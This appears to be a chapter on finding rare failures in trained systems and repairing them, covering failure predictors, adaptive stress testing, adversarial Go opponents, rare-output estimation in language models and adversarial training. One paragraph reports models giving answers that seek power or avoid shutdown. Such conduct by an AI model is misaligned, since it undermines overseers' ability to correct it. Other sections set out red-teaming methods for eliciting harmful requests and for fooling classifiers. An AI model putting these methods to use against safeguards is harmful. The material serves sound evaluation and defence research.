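Earlier versions of an agent fail more often than the finished one, so their records contain more failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these records to guide a search for failures in the finished agent. (Uesato also led the separate paper on adversarial risk.) They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid must stay standing from a given starting pose, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. In the second, a car drives around a track whose shape depends on 12 numbers, and it fails if it hits a wall.

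The search may use only starting conditions that the task can produce, so every failure it finds could also happen in ordinary runs. The simulator shows whether the body fell or the car crashed, so nobody has to label the outcomes.

After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, testing it from random starts would take about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which is more episodes than training took. Training a network to predict failures using only data from the finished agent would take many more, because one or two failures are not enough to learn from.

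Let f(x) be the probability that the finished agent fails from start x. This can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because random events during an episode can change its outcome. A searcher who knew f would find a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly from the start with the highest value. Uesato and colleagues approximate f in four steps:

1. While the agent trains, record where each episode started, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
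2. Train a second network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability of failure from the start, the training stage and the noise.
3. Freeze the finished agent, draw a large number of ordinary starts, and let the predictor score them all.
4. Run the agent only from the start with the highest score. If it does not fail, draw new starts and repeat.

The method saves time because scoring a start with a small network is far faster than simulating an episode. For each episode it ran, the search compared 10,000 starts in the humanoid task and 1,000 in driving. The predictor's training data excluded episodes from the first part of the agent's training, when the agent failed very often.

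These are the median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure, over five agents per task:

| Task | Random starts | Starts chosen by the predictor | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

(The last column is the median of the five agents' ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two columns.) In the humanoid task, the expected time to a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the procedure was 61 times faster. Comparing ten times as many starts per episode reduced the median to 11 episodes for the humanoid and 3 for driving. Comparing a tenth as many raised it to 173 and 23, still far fewer than random testing needed.

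A simpler method is to rerun the starts on which the agent failed during training, most recent first. In the humanoid task, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five agents, none of the old starts caused a failure, so the search had to go back to random ones. An agent can learn to handle the poses that once made it fall but still fall from similar ones. A predictor can also give those similar poses a high score.

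### When old and new versions fail differently

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in much the same situations as the finished agent. In the ideal case, the probability of failure splits into two factors:

f(x, version) = g(x) · h(version)

Here g describes how difficult a start is and h how error-prone a version is. If an old version fails 1,000 times as often as the new one, its records contain 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor can be badly wrong about h without harming the search, since multiplying every score by the same number does not change their order. But if the finished agent fails for a new reason, g has changed, and the starts with the highest scores may now be safe. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in that case. Their results show that the assumption held well enough in two simulated tasks.

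The same problem arises whenever a tester uses a cheap stand-in for the system of interest. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that failures of a simulator or a related policy often do not transfer to the target system. Their method tests the stand-in widely and the target sparingly, then estimates how badly the target would do in a given kind of scenario:

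estimate = average of (target score − β · stand-in score) + β · average stand-in score

The first average covers a small set of scenarios with scores for both systems, and the second covers a larger set with scores for the stand-in only. A model trained on the real tests predicts the target scores. The number β depends on how strongly the two systems' scores are correlated. If they are uncorrelated in some region, β is zero there and the stand-in has no influence.

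The method also favours scenarios unlike those already tested, so that it does not keep finding the same fault. Parashar and colleagues tried it on four tasks, including driving, grasping objects and controlling a four-legged robot. With the same number of tests on the target, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling or other adaptive methods. In two of the tasks, however, the target was itself a simulation.

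### Choosing the disturbances during a run

A search can control events throughout a run as well as how it starts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a second agent chooses what happens around the system at every step, such as a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

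Almost any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment, so finding some failure is often too easy to be useful. Lee and colleagues look for the likeliest one. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ the state of the simulation, the goal is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … , provided that the run ends in a failure

The second agent receives these rewards:

at every step: log p(xₜ | sₜ)

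at the end, if the system failed: a fixed bonus

at the end, if it did not fail: −d

The miss distance d measures how close the run came to a failure, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. Unlike a yes-or-no result, it shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first reward is higher for more likely disturbances. Suppose a sensor's errors follow a bell curve, and the agent can cause a crash either with one error of four standard deviations followed by three steps without error, or with four errors of one standard deviation. The logarithm of a bell curve falls by half the square of the error, measured in standard deviations, so the first option lowers the total by 16/2 = 8 and the second by 4 × 1/2 = 2. The second is therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, and the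 reward steers the search towards it.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, with its internal state hidden, so the search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to any promising moment and try a different continuation.

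Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of US air traffic. In 18 of them, the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot needs to react to a warning, and the pilot then followed an instruction to climb while below the other aircraft. For the other 82 encounters, they could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it. They also chose starting positions that were likely to bring the aircraft into conflict and then searched for later events that would lead to a near-collision, so the 18% is not an estimate of collision risk.

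A variant of the method runs an old and a new system with the same seeds and rewards encounters in which only the new one fails. Developers can use it to check whether an update has introduced faults, even if the update is safer overall.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving and showed that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found more likely failures than the earlier tree search. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tended to find crashes no driver could have avoided and kept finding the same type. They addressed this by adding knowledge about driving to the reward, which led to a wider range of failures.

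Most of these tests used simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, a car merges into the truck's lane while the search adds errors to the position at which the truck perceives it. They compared it with a second method, which repeatedly trains a generator on the 30% of error patterns that brought the vehicles closest together:

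| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Trained generator | 300 | 3.1% |

Both guided methods first needed 1,000 training runs. Adaptive stress testing was much more efficient than the generator, but nearly all its collisions followed one pattern, and it used errors that were far less likely than the generator's, which were about as likely as random ones. The generator caused only nine collisions. Four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the other five were failures of the planner.

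Warner and colleagues then extracted the common patterns from the stress test's error sequences. Replaying these patterns caused a collision in every scenario tested. These results depend on assumed sensor errors, which the team set as an upper limit instead of measuring, and on a simulator that they did not compare with a real truck. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also describes using the method to test systems at sea.

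### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

In a two-player game, the opponent's moves are the disturbances, and the rules already limit them to legal moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself (self-play), and its parameters stayed fixed throughout the attack.

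Wang and colleagues had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but did not use its weights. They trained an opponent to play against KataGo that, like KataGo, chose moves by searching a tree of possible continuations. A program trained by self-play normally searches as if the other side would play the way it does. The new opponent instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

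The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game against a strong program. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo, switched to later versions as its win rate rose, and then let KataGo look further ahead. As with the humanoid, the search needed weaker versions to find its first successes.

The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, by getting KataGo to pass too early. This ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

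The researchers repeated the training against the corrected version of KataGo. This took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself, and produced an opponent with a different strategy. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

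| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the passing rule only in the first two rows. Without it, the opponent won 97.3% of games at 4,096 positions. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Searching more positions therefore helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

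The opponent is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Self-play probably missed the weakness because KataGo practised against itself, and a player that strong was unlikely to try a strategy that fails against almost everyone else. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove the weaknesses that are easy to find, so finding the rest takes a dedicated search. As far as they know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although people had used KataGo as a training partner for years.

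Without further training, the opponent also beat two other superhuman programs in some games, winning 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions that arise from this strategy, but this only partly fixed the weakness.

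The study also contains evidence against the assumption that old and new versions fail alike. The strategy that beat the final KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but did not work well against an even earlier one. A strategy the opponent learned against that earliest version did not transfer well to the other two. A failure predictor that used only the oldest records would probably have pointed to the wrong positions.

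### Turning a biased search into a failure rate

The truck's 94.6% and the Go opponent's 72% come from runs that a search steered towards failure. To estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary use, a tester has to correct for the steering. Importance sampling does this by weighting each run.

Let P(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the biased search. The overall failure rate is

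p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · f(x)

The two sums are equal because Q(x) cancels. The second is an average over starts drawn from Q, with each failure counted P(x)/Q(x) times. A tester can therefore draw n starts from Q, run the agent from each, and compute

estimate of p = (1/n) · Σ wₜ · cₜ, with wₜ = P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ)

where cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it did not.

For example, suppose failures occur in only 1% of starting conditions, and 1 in 100 runs from those conditions fails. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The tester can do 10,000 runs and starts half of them from the risky conditions. Those conditions make up 0.01 of ordinary use but 0.5 of the search, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

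| | Ordinary sampling | Half the runs from risky starts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from risky starts | 100 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected estimate | 1 / 10,000 | 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 1 / 10,000 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 100% | 14% |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but ordinary sampling has a 37% chance of finding no failures. It would need about 500,000 runs to match the accuracy of the weighted estimate.

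The estimate is unbiased only if the search can reach every start from which the agent might fail. In the example, the other 5,000 runs come from the supposedly safe 99%, and each failure among them counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 failures. Suppose an unsuspected second fault, spread thinly over these starts, causes one more failure per 10,000 ordinary runs. The 5,000 runs then have a 60% chance of missing it, in which case the tester reports about half the true rate. In the remaining cases, the large weight makes the estimate too high, so the estimate is still correct on average. A tester who drew every run from the risky 1% would always miss the second fault.

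Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose Q. They prove that the estimate varies least if the search draws starts in proportion to

P(x) · √f(x)

The square root keeps the search from concentrating too much on the worst starts. A start with a 1 in 100 chance of failure gets ten times the emphasis of one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, instead of a hundred times. Since f is unknown, the predictor's estimate takes its place. A poor predictor makes the result less precise but does not bias it, as long as its scores never reach zero.

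Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 guided runs instead of 11,000 in driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 in the humanoid task. These improvements, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion. Uesato and colleagues take the reliable estimates as a sign that the predictor did not overlook an important kind of failure. They could check the estimates only because they were able to simulate 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones to find the true rate, which nobody would know in a real application.

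As a safeguard, they suggest running ordinary and guided sampling side by side and using the ordinary estimate if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of sampling.

Good estimates also help developers decide which version of an agent to deploy. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided estimates failed less than a third as often as the one chosen using ordinary testing. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

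### Rare outputs of language models

Because language models answer so many requests, behaviour that nobody observed during development can become noticeable in use, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which tests models on realistic requests, loses resolution when events are rare enough.

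Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem on a scale small enough to know the right answers. They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The event was the model giving its highest score to a particular token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

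Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times. Even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average in that many random inputs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. One uses the gradient of the target token's score to make helpful input tokens more likely, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find combinations of tokens that work only together. Both correct for the bias with weights, as in the example above.

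They also tried a method that does not search for inputs. It records the model's activations just before the output and splits each recording into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the target token. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

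Importance sampling did best, the artificial recordings came second, and both beat ordinary sampling. The position-by-position version worked better on the smaller models. The random walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them.

Importance sampling works only if the search finds some inputs that produce the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that result as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the results as random. They therefore remain interested in methods that use activations, although these did worse in their tests.

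Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with the comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned exactly zero, where Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

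Parulekar and Liu use a measure that allows zeros and propose another method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten sets of activations passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for seven thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10 million. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest, so the rare event doesn't have to turn up in a random sample. The method varies the copies according to a simplified statistical model of the activations, and some estimates were far too low where that model did not fit.

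Which method is best depends on how heavily each kind of error counts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than all the earlier ones on two of the three models and about as well as the best of them on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's own measure penalizes underestimates more heavily, giving a score of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high.

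Both studies cover single tokens, small models and inputs made of independently drawn tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. The failures that matter involve long answers or a series of actions, whose probabilities are much harder to define and compute.

### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what a test of larger models with hundreds of queries can show about a deployment with many thousands. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. They therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. These probabilities show which of the queries that passed the test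 are more likely to fail later.

More queries mean a greater chance of including a very effective one. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, suggest that for large n

−log( −log Q(n) ) grows in a straight line with log n

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger n. This means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that Q is 10⁻⁶ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two thirds of its earlier size. Multiplying by two thirds again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for n = 10,000, and once more gives 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for n = 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could easily have produced no bad answer, but in a deployment with 100,000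 queries, some query would produce one about once in 60 tries.

They tested this on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of 100 to 1,000 test queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been much further off. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries.

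The forecasts also worked for questions with two possible answers, one of which had the model seek power or avoid being shut down. The queries differed in the instructions that gave the model its role, such as medical or sales assistant. The forecast for the worst instructions was off by an average of 5 percentage points. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

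Many weak queries can matter as much as one strong one. If every query has an elicitation probability of only 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad answer to 100,000 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

To limit computation, most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one exact text, although many different answers could be harmful. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

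The deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running them. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and some adapt to the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts for unseen queries, but it used 30% of its 7,725 queries as the test and the other 70% as the deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice as large as the test.

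A forecast can also fail if queries and deployment come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a separate kind of failure that affects a small share ε of inputs. The chance that a test of m inputs contains none of them while a deployment of N inputs contains at least one is approximately

e^(−mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

If one input in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 inputs and a deployment of a million have a 99% chance that the test contains no such input and the deployment contains at least one. The straight line is then fitted only to ordinary inputs, and a better fit or more samples per query would not reveal the missing kind.

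## Using the failures to improve the model

The obvious way to repair a model is to train it on the failures found by a search. Doing this once is rarely enough, because the retrained model has failures of its own. Adversarial training therefore repeats the search at every parameter update, so the model always trains on the failures of its current version.

### A minimisation around a maximisation

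Adversarial training puts the failure search inside the training formula:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in N(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

The inner maximisation looks for the worst allowed input near each training example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss there. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Hold θ fixed and search the allowed set around each example for an input with a high loss.
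3. Hold those inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and change θ slightly to lower it.
4. Discard the inputs and go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the inputs as constants, although a different θ would have led the search to different ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, where a tiny change in θ changes the worst-case loss by as much as it changes the loss at the current worst input. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't hold exactly, since neurons switch on and off abruptly and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but in their experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

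Two classifiers from the discussion of tilted boundaries show what the new objective changes. One has the score x₁ and the other x₁ + 100 · x₂, where x₂ barely varies in the data. Both give the input (1, 0) a score of 1, which is a loss of 0.31 for logistic regression. With a budget of 0.05, the worst input for the tilted classifier is (0.95, −0.05), which has a score of 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and a loss of 4.07. The other classifier's loss never exceeds 0.33 within the same budget. The two classifiers have almost the same loss in ordinary training, but adversarial training strongly favours the one that ignores x₂.

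The search makes each update more expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost in forward passes. An ordinary update costs about three, because its backward pass takes as much computation as two forward ones. A search step costs about two, since its backward pass needs only the slopes for the input. An update with k search steps therefore costs

2k + 3 forward passes

This gives 5 for a single step and 23 for ten. Bartoldson and colleagues' own updates take 27, nine times as much as ordinary ones, because their loss also compares the network's outputs on the changed and unchanged images.

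### What the search contributes

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST digits, giving equal weight in the loss to each original digit and to a copy altered by one step of the fast gradient sign method. The error rate on digits altered this way, by up to 0.25 per pixel, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise added left this rate at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the search rather than from the extra variety in the training data.

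The repaired network's error rate on unchanged digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. It fell further, to an average of 0.78%, when Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged the network and used the error on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop training.

One of their results looks less reassuring today because it suggests some gradient masking. Digits changed to fool the old network made the new one fail 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than digits changed with the new network's own gradient. With 10,000 test digits, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A search that uses a network's own gradient should cause more failures than images made to fool another network.

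Mądry and colleagues put projected gradient descent (PGD) into the loop in place of the single step. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 brightness levels and a maximum-norm budget of 8, and tested with 20 steps. These are the accuracies of their larger network after three kinds of training:

| Training | Unchanged images | After a single step | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
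| Against a single step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row has the best score against the single-step search it trained on, but no measured robustness against PGD. It classifies images changed by the single-step search more accurately than unchanged ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had reported the same effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. The single-step search uses the true label to choose how to change an image, so a network can learn to infer the label from the pattern of the change.

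Training against PGD also needs a larger network, because the decision boundary has to stay outside a region around each image. A narrower version of the CIFAR-10 network reached 79.4% accuracy on unchanged images and 43.7% under PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained the smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

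### Current records and what they cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four searches. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 adversarially trained entries with ordinary models. These are the top entries for maximum-norm changes (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes):

| Dataset | Budget in brightness levels | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images | Best ordinary model |
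|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

This list is incomplete, and its newest entry is from 2024. That year, a much larger network adversarially trained on web images beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points, which puts it at about 71%.

All three records in the table come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified networks that others had already trained. The method measures the average of each channel of activations over the training set, then replaces any activation close to that average with the average itself. This removes small variations that a search could exploit, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, the replacement step passes back no slope for the activations it changes, and such steps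 can mask the gradient. We therefore can't tell from AutoAttack's score alone how much of the extra 1.57 points is real robustness. The safer figure is 73.71%, though the difference may matter little in practice.

Bartoldson and colleagues set that earlier record. They trained on 500 million samples, mostly artificial images from generative models, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also fitted formulas to over 200 training runs to predict the effect of larger networks and more data. The formulas predict that accuracy on attacked images will level off at around 90%, close to the 90.46% the researchers estimated for people on the same images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Using the same amount of computation more efficiently is more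 promising. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored almost a percentage point higher.

ImageNet training usually uses shorter searches. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes networks that were trained on inputs found with three-step PGD. Two of the largest were trained for 300 passes through about 1.28 million images, which required more than a billion search steps for each network.

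### Lowering the loss without removing the failures

The trouble with training on the result of a search follows from the definition of obscurity, the gap between the true risk and what a search finds:

loss found by the search = adversarial risk − obscurity

Training lowers the left-hand side. It can do this by reducing the risk, which the developer wants, or by increasing the obscurity, which only makes the search worse. The training formula does not distinguish between the two.

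The two-input model used earlier to explain gradient steps shows how training against a single-step search can go wrong. The search overshoots the failure and ends at a point with a higher margin than the start. The logistic loss at that point is 0.46, compared with 0.53 at the unchanged input and 0.72 at the failure. A developer who trained this model against single steps would see a low loss, and the training would do little to correct the failure.

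In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that single-step training can work nearly as well as PGD training if the search starts from a random point, and that it then takes minutes instead of hours on CIFAR-10. But sometimes, within one pass through the data, the model's accuracy against PGD attacks fell to almost zero while its accuracy against the single-step attack stayed high. They named this catastrophic overfitting.

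Later single-step methods delay the collapse but do not always prevent it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained CIFAR-100 networks at four budgets with a single-step method that adds noise to the starting point. At three of the budgets, these networks' accuracy under AutoAttack was within about a percentage point of the accuracy of networks trained with ten-step PGD. At the fourth, it was 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training. Developers can catch such a collapse by running a short PGD search on a few hundred validation images after each pass through the training data.

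More thorough searches can cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) compared two such searches on an MNIST network with a budget of 20 brightness levels. One was L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues had used. The other was their own, which uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It looks for the nearest failure within the region where the same neurons stay on, because the network is linear there.

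Bastani and colleagues searched around every training digit, added the failures to the training set, continued training, and repeated the procedure once. They then measured the share of test digits for which each search could find a failure:

| Repair | Failures found by L-BFGS | Failures found by linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Two rounds with L-BFGS | 0.99% | 6.97% |
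| Two rounds with linear programming | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Repairing the network with L-BFGS reduced the failures that L-BFGS found by a quarter, but linear programming still found nearly as many as before. Repairing it with linear programming, the stronger search, reduced the failures found by both methods, which is a reason to train with the strongest search that is practical. The choice of test matters even more than these figures suggest. On the unrepaired network, the fast gradient sign method found a failure for only one of the 10,000 test digits, so a developer who relied on it would have seen little reason to repair the network.

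Ten years later, this still affects comparisons between repairs. Gonçalves and colleagues added small modules to a CIFAR-10 network that rescale or suppress some of its activations, and trained every version against ten-step PGD. Their own module is called A3, and CAS and CIFS are older ones:

| Network | Unchanged images | 20 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
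| With CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

A3 gained 9.5 percentage points under a longer version of the search used in training, but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. A developer who tested only with PGD would have ranked CAS and CIFS above the plain network, although both did slightly worse than it under AutoAttack.

### Other changes, other images

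A repair can also cover too few kinds of change. Yan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against maximum-norm changes, which alter each pixel value by at most a set amount, here 8 levels. The network kept 45.81% accuracy under them. When the search could instead make larger changes to fewer pixels, with a limit on the sum of all changes, accuracy fell to 8.05%. Training against both kinds raised the share of images classified correctly under both from 8.05% to 40.37%. Accuracy under maximum-norm changes fell by about five points, and accuracy on unchanged images stayed about the same.

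Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network seemed at first to resist kinds of change it had not been trained on. PGD found no failures even with a Euclidean budget of 4.5, large enough to turn some digits into others. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's predicted labels, then found failures at much smaller distances. The network had learned to set each pixel to black or white at certain thresholds, which probably masked the gradient that PGD relies on. It was still more robust to Euclidean changes than an ordinary network, but far less robust than the PGD results had suggested.

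A network can overfit to the failures used in training, because they belong to particular images. When Yan and colleagues trained a network against maximum-norm changes alone, the version that scored best during training had 78.60% accuracy on unchanged test images and 45.81% under attack. By the end of training, accuracy had risen to 82.37% on unchanged images and fallen to 41.73% under attack. Developers watching only ordinary validation accuracy would have kept the less robust version. They can avoid this by choosing the version with the highest accuracy under attack on separate validation images, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014.

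### Repairing Go programs and a text filter

Go is a good test of whether repairs last, because a win is unambiguous and a new opponent can be trained after each repair. After Wang and colleagues beat KataGo by capturing rings of stones, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each time training fresh opponents against the result:

| Repair | Games won by the new opponent |
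|---|---|
| KataGo's developers train it on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training the program and its opponent in turn | 81% |
| A new program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the repairs worked well against the old opponents, so a developer who had tested only against those would have thought the problem was solved. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on capturing rings. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the trap, but not the general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

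This is discouraging because Go is an easier case than most. The rules define every legal input, and the right answer is never in doubt. Tseng and colleagues cannot rule out that training for more than nine rounds would have closed the gap, but each round has to cover a whole class of positions, while the opponent needs only one that still works.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, a 2022 project led by Daniel Ziegler at Redwood Research, used people to search for failures. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards, contractors took an average of 44 minutes to find a new failure, up from 20. With the help of a software tool, they took 26 minutes, up from 13. The classifier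 did not get worse on ordinary text.

The project's goal was a classifier that almost never fails. By that standard the result was modest, since a person could still find a failure in under an hour. The time needed to find one is nonetheless a useful measure of what the repair achieved, because it doesn't imply that no failures remain.
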